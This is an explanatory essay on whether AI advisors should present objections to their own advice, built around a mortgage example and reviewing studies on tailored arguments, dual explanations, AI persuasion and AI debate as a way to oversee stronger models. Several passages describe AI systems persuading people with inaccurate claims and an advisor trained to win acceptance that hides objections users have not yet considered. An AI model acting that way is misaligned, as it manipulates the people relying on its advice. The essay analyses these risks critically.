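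Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, tested whether arguments work better when they fit the user's preferences. Participants first filled in a questionnaire that measured how much they cared about features of a house, such as its location and appearance. The system used these weights to value a house:

value = sum of (weight of each feature × how good the house is on that feature)

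It also used them to decide which points were strong enough to mention, including points against the house. For the same house, it told one user about the heavy traffic and another about both the traffic and the distance to the park.

In the experiment, 30 people each chose their four favourite houses from a set. The system then showed each person a new house it had designed to suit them. One group read an argument for the house that reflected their own preferences, another read an argument for an imaginary average buyer who cared equally about everything, and a third saw no argument. People who read the tailored argument rated the new house an average of 0.88 standard deviations above the average for their shortlist, significantly higher than the 0.33 for those who read the general argument (p = 0.04) and the 0.25 for those who saw no argument (p = 0.03).

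With only ten people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and most of the other measures showed no significant differences. The experiment measured how much people liked the house, not whether they chose well. The system had designed every new house to suit its reader, so the results cannot show whether a tailored argument would have sold people an unsuitable one just as effectively. Afterwards, people who read the tailored argument spent less time looking through the other houses than people who saw no argument (2 minutes 44 seconds against 3 minutes 56 seconds). They may have been satisfied sooner, or the argument may have discouraged them from looking further.

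The same kind of preference model could rank objections. A simple version would multiply the weight the user gives a feature by how much better the alternative scores on it. If a variable rate scores 0.7 higher than a fixed one on flexibility and 0.1 higher on price, flexibility would be the stronger objection to the fixed rate unless the user gives price at least seven times as much weight.

| Owner | Weight on flexibility | Weight on price | Flexibility objection | Price objection |
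|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to move | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.28** | 0.02 |
| Plans to stay | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.035 | **0.05** |

The advisor should tell the owner who expects to move about the early repayment charge, and the one who plans to stay about the price. Carenini and Moore tested only arguments in favour of a house, so their results don't show whether tailored objections help people decide.

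Newer systems can tailor arguments without a questionnaire. *ARGUS* (2026) describes one that plans an argument around the audience's values and revises it repeatedly. Another language model scores each draft on qualities including persuasiveness and accuracy, and the system keeps the best version. An advisor could use the same method to find the objection a user would take most seriously. But the most persuasive objection may not be the most important one. For example, an owner who hates paying fees might be swayed more by a small fee than by the risk of a large charge.

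In the mortgage case, the advisor could ask the owner how likely they are to move within two years. The answer would be a better measure of the main objection's strength than a language model's guess of 0.7.

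## What users do when shown both sides

The mortgage advisor might raise the right objection, that moving within two years would mean paying an early repayment charge, but not answer it. The owner may then realize that the advice is wrong for them, or may just lose confidence in good advice.

Counterarguments can change people's minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two moral dilemmas and then read a language model's argument against their own judgement. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 37% reversed theirs on whether to push someone in front of the trolley to save the five. The model argued against whatever participants had chosen, so it could have moved them away from a good answer as easily as towards one.

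A counterargument helps people tell good advice from bad only if it discourages them from accepting wrong answers more than right ones. Testing this requires questions with known answers.

### Dissent from a second model

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or the work of paid writers who had only seen the hotel's name and website. A simple statistical model gave its verdict on each review and was right about 12 of them. There were four groups, which saw:

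- the verdict alone
- the verdict, with the words that supported it highlighted
- the verdict and supporting words, followed by a second model's opposite verdict and the words that supported that
- the verdict, with the first model's evidence for both sides highlighted

People who saw the second model's dissent agreed with wrong verdicts less often than people who saw only the supporting words (p < .001), but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if the dissent had only made people reject right verdicts. But if accuracy really stayed the same while people accepted fewer wrong verdicts, they must also have rejected more right ones. With 12 right verdicts and 8 wrong ones, a 15-point fall in agreement with the wrong ones would offset a 10-point fall in agreement with the right ones. The people who saw the dissent also reported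 the lowest trust in the AI.

The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Every review therefore came with a dissent, so the presence of one didn't help people tell which verdicts to doubt. The same would be true of an advisor that attaches an objection to every answer. In the full test set, the models disagreed on only 10% of the reviews, so in ordinary use a dissent would be rare, and people could treat it as a sign to look more carefully.

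People who saw one model's evidence for both sides relied on wrong verdicts more than people who saw the second model's dissent (p = .009). But the dissent group also learned that another model had reached the opposite verdict, which may have influenced them more than the highlighted words did, so the result doesn't necessarily show that an advisor should get its objections from a different model. An advisor that recommends fixing and then mentions the repayment charge is closer to the one-model version, because it keeps its recommendation.

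### Fact-checking with arguments for both answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested arguments written in full sentences. The researchers asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claims' writers had tried to make them hard to judge, and half were false. The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, without a verdict.

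| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages from a search system | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The two-sided explanation made people much more accurate than the one-sided version did on claims that ChatGPT got wrong (p = .009), but less accurate on claims it got right (p = .008). Part of both changes may be due to hiding the verdict, since people could no longer just copy it.

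The two-sided arguments did not significantly beat the Wikipedia passages on either kind of claim. People took about 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 with the one-sided explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages did not save time. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with both were right less often than people with the passages alone, though the paper does not report that difference as significant.

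The workers also explained in writing how they had decided. When shown two-sided arguments, they said in 42% of their comments that one side was more convincing, and in 27% that both sides had ended up supporting the same answer. For example, one false claim concerned "the only verified original sled" from the film *Citizen Kane*, and ChatGPT mentioned more than one sled even when arguing that the claim was true. Sometimes ChatGPT argued for the opposite side from the one the researchers had requested.

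These failures helped readers, because they showed that ChatGPT could not make a good case for the wrong answer. But ChatGPT also invented facts to support the wrong side. For example, it defended one false claim by saying that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. The experiment used GPT-3.5, and a stronger model would probably contradict itself less often.

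### The exam-problem experiment

Palod and colleagues ran a more recent test of two-sided explanations, using entrance-exam problems. Each participant saw eight hard problems with an AI's answer to each, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not easily solve the problems themselves.

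Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw the answer with either the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation, or a dual explanation that argued both for and against the answer. The one-sided explanation had a limit of 250 words, and the dual explanation had a limit of 250 words per side.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Gap between the two | False trust | Accuracy |
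|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's figures for recall and accuracy differ slightly in places, and the table uses the ones that are consistent with each other. In the paper's main results, traces and dual explanations tie for the highest accuracy, at 60.4%.

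In Palod and colleagues' study, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was wider with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and it was as wide with traces as with dual explanations. These results do not support the paper's claim that only the dual explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw dual explanations, summaries or traces all accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, though those who saw traces accepted only 0.2 points fewer wrong answers. The paper incorrectly describes the dual explanation as the only condition in which people did both.

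Unlike the one-sided explanation, the dual explanation did not make people accept more answers overall. People accepted 57.3% of the answers whether they saw the dual explanation or only the answer, compared with 66.0% for the one-sided explanation. The published percentages imply that the answer-only and dual groups each accepted 110 of 192 answers, of which 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 in the dual group. The dual explanation therefore seems to have changed which answers people accepted but not how many, though the difference is only seven answers.

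The statistical evidence is also mixed. The paper's regression, which accounts for differences between people and between problems, found that people accepted significantly more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with dual ones (p = .017). But a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about .12, and the paper's interval for the effect includes zero. In the regression, accuracy was higher with dual explanations than with the answer alone (p = .032), but the interval for that difference also includes zero, running from −2.6 to +17.0 points. Accuracy with dual explanations was not significantly higher than with any other explanation, and was nearly the same as with the trace (p = .933).

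The benefit of the dual explanation may depend on what the user already knows. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. On problems they thought they could solve with more time, accuracy was 64.0% with the dual explanation and 47.4% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could not solve, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace (58.9%) than with the dual explanation (56.7%).

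When people said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 61.5% of the time with the dual explanation and 80.0% with the AI's answer alone. Perhaps the objections made them doubt what they knew. But the 61.5% may come from as few as 13 judgements, so that explanation still needs testing.

### Why an objection might help

Palod and colleagues print one dual explanation in full, for a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly. The case against the answer is only that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, make a mistake in integration by parts, or forget to halve the result, since there is no actual mistake to identify.

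If the model usually finds a specific error in wrong answers but can only list hypothetical errors in right ones, a careful reader can use the quality of the objection to judge which answers to trust. If it lists the same possible errors either way, the objection doesn't help the reader judge the answer and may only make them anxious. The study did not compare the quality of the objections to right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether people used this clue.

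People judged answers more accurately when they found a dual explanation helpful, but less accurately when they found a trace helpful. They found 72.4% of the dual explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and judged the answer correctly in 64.0% of those cases, compared with 50.9% of the others. With traces, they judged correctly 55.8% of the time when they found the text helpful and 66.7% of the time when they did not. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, which is far too often given that half the answers were wrong.

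### When the advisor is usually right

Palod and colleagues made the AI wrong half the time, because mistakes need to be common for an experiment to show who notices them. Most advisors that people would want to use are right more often. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, assumes that the acceptance rates from the experiment would stay the same with a more accurate AI.

People with the dual explanation accepted 11.1 points fewer wrong answers than people with the one-sided explanation, but also 6.3 points fewer right ones. By the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, with *p* again the share of the AI's answers that are right,

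advantage of dual explanations = (1 − *p*) × 11.1 − *p* × 6.3

in percentage points of accuracy. This reaches zero when *p* is 11.1 ÷ 17.4, or about 64%. With a more accurate AI, one-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements. Using the slightly higher recall that the paper gives elsewhere for one-sided explanations, the break-even point is about 60%.

| AI's accuracy | Answer only | Trace | One-sided | Dual |
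|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 61% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 58% | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 74% | 72% | 67% |

Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but accepting a wrong answer is often worse than rejecting a right one. Suppose it is *k* times as costly. Dual explanations are then the better choice if

*k* > (*p* × 6.3) ÷ [(1 − *p*) × 11.1]

*k* has to be more than about 2.3 if the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than about 11 if it is right 95% of the time (or 12 with the higher recall figure).

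Whether a real decision passes this test depends on what the user does after rejecting the advice. Suppose the homeowner who rejects good advice pays a broker £300 for a second opinion and then fixes the mortgage rate anyway, while accepting bad advice would lead to a £5,000 repayment charge. Accepting bad advice costs about 17 times as much, so the dual explanation is worth having even at 95%. But if the homeowner who rejects good advice takes a variable rate and later cannot afford the payments, rejecting good advice could cost more than accepting bad advice.

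The same calculation for Si and colleagues' experiment gives a break-even point of 60%, and *k* has to be about 13 at 95%. The close match is partly luck, since both experiments were small and Si's two-sided version also hid the verdict. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims in that study, above the break-even point. The study's figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided arguments, compared with the 74% measured with one-sided explanations.

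### Why the rates might change

The bottom row of the table gives reason to doubt the table's underlying assumption. Someone who accepted every answer from a 95% accurate AI would be right 95% of the time, but the predicted accuracy there is at most 74%. People who used such an AI regularly would probably notice that it was usually right and start accepting more of its answers, whatever explanation they saw. The difference between one-sided and dual explanations could then shrink a lot.

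It could also move in favour of dual explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw explanations relied on the AI more, but their decisions were no more accurate, even though the AI was accurate enough for the calculation above to predict an improvement. An exploratory analysis suggests that they became worse at judging when to follow the AI, which cancelled out the benefit of following it more often. If this happens generally, a better AI will increase the benefit of one-sided explanations by less than the table suggests.

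A more accurate model would also avoid most of the easy mistakes, and users might find the remaining ones harder to spot even when shown an objection. It might write better objections, though. But if it could reliably find the flaw in its own wrong answers, it should correct those answers before giving them, and the user would never need to see the objection.

The break-even point is very uncertain because the 6.3-point fall in acceptance of right answers was not statistically significant (p = .114). If dual explanations do not actually reduce acceptance of right answers, they are better than one-sided explanations at any accuracy below 100%. If the true fall is as large as the fall for wrong answers, one-sided explanations are better whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

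*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations to people whose trust in an advisor is low. An advisor could similarly reserve counterarguments for people who trust it too much.

### When two AIs argue

In the experiments so far, nobody replied to the counterargument. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge and can respond to each other. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

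Human judges have done better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in assessing claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was a much worse advisor than most people would choose to use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate made people significantly more accurate, while consultancy only made them more confident.

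*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges instead of people. In three of five pairings of models, debate cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, and the judge rejected right answers about as often under both. An advisor's counterargument should have the same effect. But debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether the answer was right. An advisor that knows no more than the user about the user's plans to move would be a poor critic of advice that depends on those plans.

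These experiments cannot separate the improvement that came from hearing the opposing case from the improvement that came from the replies, but they show that one-sided argument is an easy baseline to beat when the AI is often wrong.

### Whether people understand more

Even if a counterargument does not change someone's decision, it might help them understand the subject. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested this with 85 participants, mostly students, who used a chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. Afterwards they rated their own understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

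One group used an ordinary chatbot that gave full answers. A second used a version that challenged them with counterarguments, plausible wrong alternatives and questions about the difference. A third had to explain the chatbot's answers back to it, and a fourth received hints instead of solutions.

People who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept 4.65 out of 5 on average. But they scored an average of 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, the lowest of the four groups.

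People who used the counterargument version did not get significantly higher marks than those with the ordinary chatbot, either for the concept (p = .970) or for the puzzle (p = .080), although the paper's discussion describes a one-point gain as significant. The puzzle result would have passed the usual threshold as a single comparison, but the researchers made three and rightly corrected for this. The puzzle difference was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations, so a bigger experiment might well confirm it. Hints had the clearest effect, raising puzzle marks by 1.14 standard deviations (p = .002).

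The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the counterarguments. All three alternative chatbots gave shorter answers than the ordinary one and offered summaries and quizzes, which may have helped people learn. It is hard to tell whether the counterarguments changed how well people felt they understood, because the paper's questionnaire results for understanding repeat its statistics for the marked answers almost exactly, probably by mistake.

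One participant said that the counterargument version "made me think more deeply", and its users reported the highest mental demand but the lowest frustration. Their frustration may have been low partly because they could ignore the challenges. The chatbot offered them about 2.5 quizzes with contrasting questions per task, and they answered about 0.8. Eleftheriou and colleagues acknowledge that people who skip the challenges may use the system much like an ordinary chatbot. The mortgage owner, for example, could read "fix the rate", scroll past the repayment charge and sign.

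## Rebutting the counterargument

An advisor can also answer its own objection. In the original mortgage conversation, it warned the owner about the early repayment charge and then replied that the owner could transfer the loan to a new home. That reply spares the owner needless worry if it is true and complete, but otherwise it wrongly reassures them about the charge.

Replies to an objection work in different ways, and each gives the owner something different to check.

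| Reply | In the mortgage case | What the owner should check |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the fact | "This lender drops the charge after the first year." | The contract |
| Show that the fact does no harm | "You can transfer the loan, so you won't pay the charge." | Whether the lender would agree to a transfer |
| Outweigh it | "The charge is £5,000, but a rate rise could cost you the house." | How likely each one is |
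| Change the advice | "Then fix for two years instead of five." | Whether two years is long enough to protect the budget |

In the last row, the objection succeeds. An advisor that never concedes an objection is probably defending its recommendation rather than testing it.

### What persuasion research found

Long before chatbots, communication researchers compared one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which mention them. Allen's *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (1991) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they refuted the opposing argument, but less persuasive when they left it unanswered.

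*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports both effect sizes from O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis. The last column below shows what each correlation would mean if half of all readers agreed with the message.

| Two-sided message | Studies | Correlation with persuasion, compared with one-sided | Readers who agree, two-sided against one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
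| Refutes the objection | 42 | .08 | 54% against 46% |
| Leaves it unanswered | 65 | −.05 | 47.5% against 52.5% |

The two rows come from different studies, so the gap between them is only an indirect estimate of what a rebuttal adds. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports a more direct test, which compared all three versions across 17 messages and found the same order. Messages that refuted objections persuaded most, one-sided messages came next, and messages that left objections unanswered persuaded least.

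These effects are small and vary a lot. Across all 107 comparisons, the average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages is practically zero (*r* = −0.002), because the effects of the two kinds of two-sided message cancel out. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the next study's effect would probably fall, runs from −0.28 to 0.27. Part of that spread comes from mixing the two kinds, but sorting persuasion studies into narrower groups usually shrinks such ranges only a little. A company that adds rebuttals to its advisor therefore can't assume that they will make its advice either more or less persuasive.

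The variation may be partly due to what the audience already knows. *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion* describes an experiment with 150 people on an unfamiliar issue. When the researchers gave people counterarguments beforehand, a message that acknowledged them at the start persuaded more than one that did so at the end or not at all. When people had no counterarguments in mind, the message that acknowledged them at the start persuaded less than the other two.

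This creates a bad incentive, because an advisor trained to win acceptance would do best by raising only the objections its users have already thought of. An owner who already worries about the repayment charge would get a careful answer, but one who had never heard of it, and so needs the warning more, would not learn that it exists.

### When the advice is wrong

Some theories of argument hold that people who make a claim have a duty to answer objections to it. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* finds that this duty does not conflict with persuading people, since those who answer objections also tend to persuade more. This is reassuring when honest speakers give good advice, but speakers with bad advice also gain from answering objections, and the meta-analyses did not sort the messages by whether their conclusions were true.

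A rebuttal could therefore undo the caution that the counterargument created. In the exam-problem experiment, people accepted wrong answers about 11 points less often with dual explanations than with one-sided ones. If the advisor had then answered each objection, people might have accepted wrong answers as often as they did with one-sided explanations, despite having more to read.

Nobody in that experiment replied to the objections, so it cannot show whether this would happen. A direct test would give all participants the same answer, reasons and objection, but show only half the participants the advisor's reply. Some of the answers would have to be wrong. If the reply has about the effect the meta-analyses imply (a correlation of about .13), the test would need about 460 people, each judging one answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It is more important to find out whether replies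 affect people's judgments of right and wrong answers differently, but that would take several times as many people.

A rebuttal helps people judge advice only if good replies are harder to find when the advice is wrong. Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time, and that it can write a convincing reply to the main objection for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The odds formula used earlier for explanations then gives:

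| The reply is | Odds that the advice is right | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Convincing | 4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Weak | 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.4) = 1 to 1 | 50% |

In this example, a weak reply tells the owner much more than a strong one. Experiments on counterargument availability offer some evidence that people respond appropriately to weak replies. They suggest that an inadequate refutation can strengthen people's resistance and make a message less persuasive. But people have to notice that the refutation is inadequate. Persuasion studies have repeatedly found that people are better at telling good arguments from poor ones when they think hard about them, for example because the subject affects them personally. A mortgage should matter enough to an owner to prompt that kind of thought, but one who is tired of paperwork may see that there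 is a reply and assume someone has dealt with the problem.

### What makes an AI's replies persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 people in total, in which 19 language models tried to persuade participants of assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation.

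Chatting with a model changed people's opinions more than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Unlike a fixed message, a chat lets the model answer the person's own doubts. But the chats also contained more text, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from answering those doubts.

Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values moved opinion less than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

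Hackenburg and colleagues also had the model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. But across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that selected rebuttals by how often users then accepted the advice would be using much the same method, perhaps without thinking of it as persuasion.

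*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the study that found AI better than professional canvassers at raising donations, also compared AI with 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

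The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write short replies at a human pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit changed both length and speed, so the result does not show which mattered more. Still, a short rebuttal seems a sensible default for an advisor because it gives the user fewer claims to check and more chance to think of an answer.

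People in the study were very poor at noticing false claims. Their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The detail in a reply about transferring the loan may therefore reassure an owner, whether or not it is correct.

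Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring in politics, where people can change their minds before they vote, but less so when people act on the advice right away, such as by signing a five-year mortgage the same evening.

Unlike ordinary advisors, these models were instructed to persuade, and the issues were mostly matters of opinion. The studies also do not measure how often people accept wrong advice. They do show that a fluent reply full of factual claims can persuade people even when it is inaccurate, so developers cannot rely on users to spot bad replies.

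### Giving the objection its own advocate

When an advisor writes both the objection and the reply, it decides how strong the objection will be and always has the last word. Alternatively, a second AI could argue the other side.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debates of this kind in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews the early results, which were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in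 the same situation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate without such a hidden text had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

An AI mortgage advisor often does have something like a hidden text, since it may have read a 40-page contract that the owner has not. A second AI with the same contract could point the owner to the clause that limits transfers, and the owner could then read it. Neither AI would have such an advantage over the owner in judging whether they are likely to move.

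In the October 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false, and then chose again after a debate or a consultancy. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, a single copy defended one statement for three rounds. The number of people who switched can be calculated from the published percentages.

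| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and the change after consultancy was not. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score of 53 right out of 92 is also not far above the 46 expected from guessing, and a simple comparison of the two groups' final scores shows no significant difference.

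Changes of answer are better evidence because they do not depend on where each group started. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. People changed their answers more often after a consultancy (34 of 80) than after a debate (23 of 92), but only the changes after a debate were mainly towards the correct answer.

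In one debate, for example, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the country had only supported research and then lost interest. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent had to argue that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use. A reader who has heard of Concorde can immediately tell which debater is right.

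This is an unusually easy lie to refute. The researchers required each debater to keep to a general position, so the false side often had to deny that a well-known technology existed. False claims about a household's finances would rarely contradict anything so well known. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

The debaters wrote their turns at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. An advisor that answers its own objection always speaks second. A designer could correct for this by having a second AI argue for the objection, and either making both write at once or letting the second AI answer the rebuttal. For example, if the advisor says the loan is transferable, the second AI might reply that the lender can refuse the transfer if the owner's income has fallen.

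### Should people or models judge the exchange?

A company might prefer to have a model judge each debate and show users only the result. Carro and colleagues found that this is risky. After debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance (p = .068), and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debates could do little to improve their accuracy but could still reduce it.

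Human judges did better when the researchers combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When people discussed the question in a group instead, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, so the discussion didn't improve accuracy. A couple choosing a mortgage might do well to read the arguments and write down their answers separately before discussing them.

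### An advisor that chooses its own side

The comparison with consultancy is less fair to a single advisor than it seems, because the researchers told each consultant which statement to defend, whether it was true or false. A real advisor defends the answer it thinks is right, and a good advisor is usually right.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. After the consultancies, 34 of the 80 people had changed their answer. If half the consultants were defending the true statement, about 40 people would have started out disagreeing with their consultant. If everyone who switched moved towards the consultant's side, the consultants would have won over 34 of those 40, and people would have ended up agreeing with about 91% of the consultants who were right and 94% of those who were wrong.

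People this compliant would do well with a good advisor. If the consultant chose its own side and was right 80% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time at the same rates, well above the 57.6% after debate. The consultant would need to be right only about 60% of the time to match debate. This is the most favourable case for the consultant, since some people probably switched away from its side, and the study does not report results separately for right and wrong consultants. In this case, people would also accept nearly every mistake the consultant made.

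Kenton and colleagues tested the more realistic arrangement, in which the AIs could choose which answer to defend, with language models as the judges. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often after debates than after consultancies, so debate's advantage in catching errors doesn't come only from forcing consultants to defend wrong answers. As with dual explanations, whether debate is worth the extra effort depends on how often the advisor is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

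A designer could combine a verdict with a debate by having the advisor state its answer and how sure it is, then having a second copy of the model argue against that answer. The user would still see the advisor's own answer and confidence, which a debate between two assigned sides hides. Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of the same model, so a company may not need a different model for the second role, though two copies are likely to miss the same things.

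The main danger is that a persuasive opponent could talk many users out of good advice. When the advisor is right 95% of the time, an opponent that must always object will nearly always argue for the worse answer. It would help to let the opponent say that it has found no serious objection, and to tell users how often its past objections were justified.

### Signs of an honest rebuttal

Most advisors will probably keep answering their own objections, because this costs less and is quicker to read. Users therefore need a way to tell whether a reply addresses the objection or just ends the discussion.

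One sign is that the reply says what it leaves unanswered. "You can transfer the loan, so moving isn't a problem" sounds complete. A better reply would add that the lender will check the owner's income again and may refuse, and that a transfer is no help if the owner moves abroad. The advisor could also estimate how much of the risk remains:

remaining expected cost = chance of the problem × chance that the reply fails × cost

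Suppose the owner has a 30% chance of moving within two years and the charge is £5,000. Without a transfer, the expected cost is £1,500. If a transfer would fail one time in five, the option to transfer lowers the expected cost to £300. That makes the reply a good one, but an unlucky owner will still pay the full £5,000. If any move would probably be to another country, the chance that the transfer fails is close to 100%, and the reply barely weakens the objection.

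Another sign is whether the advisor's confidence changes. An advisor that takes objections seriously should sometimes become less sure after considering one. It should not expect to become less sure on average, though, because then it ought to have been less sure from the start. Suppose it is 80% confident before looking for objections. If one search in four finds a serious problem that cuts its confidence to 50%, then the other three should leave it at 90%:

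0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 90% = 80%

An advisor that reports 80% whatever objections it finds is not using them to judge its answer. Sometimes an unchanged figure is justified, because the advisor had already allowed for the objection in its first figure. An objection based on new information, such as a job offer the owner has only just mentioned, is therefore a better test.

A model can also learn to report a small drop in confidence because it sounds thoughtful. A company can check for this by comparing many answers once it knows which were correct. If the drops are meaningful, answers where the model lowered its confidence after an objection should be wrong more often than answers where it did not. Carro and colleagues' study found a similar pattern in people's own confidence. Among people who read debates, 61.3% of final judgements were right, compared with 74.0% among those who rated their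 confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

The owner can repeat the earlier test of changing one fact and asking again, this time adding that the lender does not allow transfers. The advisor may recommend a shorter fix, or say that the answer depends on how likely the move is. If it recommends five years just as firmly but answers the objection differently, then the transfer was never its reason for dismissing the charge.

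## Giving reasons only when asked

In the mortgage conversation, the owner had to ask for the reasons and then ask again for the best objection. An owner who asked for neither would have signed a five-year deal without hearing about the early repayment charge. A designer can choose what prompts the advisor to give the objection.

| Trigger | In the mortgage case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The charge appears under every "fix" | The owner learns to skip it |
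| On request | A button beside the answer offers the best objection | The owner never presses it |
| After the user answers | The owner picks "fix" or "variable", then sees the advice and the objection | It takes longer, and the owner may cling to the first answer |
| When the system judges it necessary | The advisor mentions the charge because the owner seems too trusting | The system misjudges the owner |

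### The case for waiting

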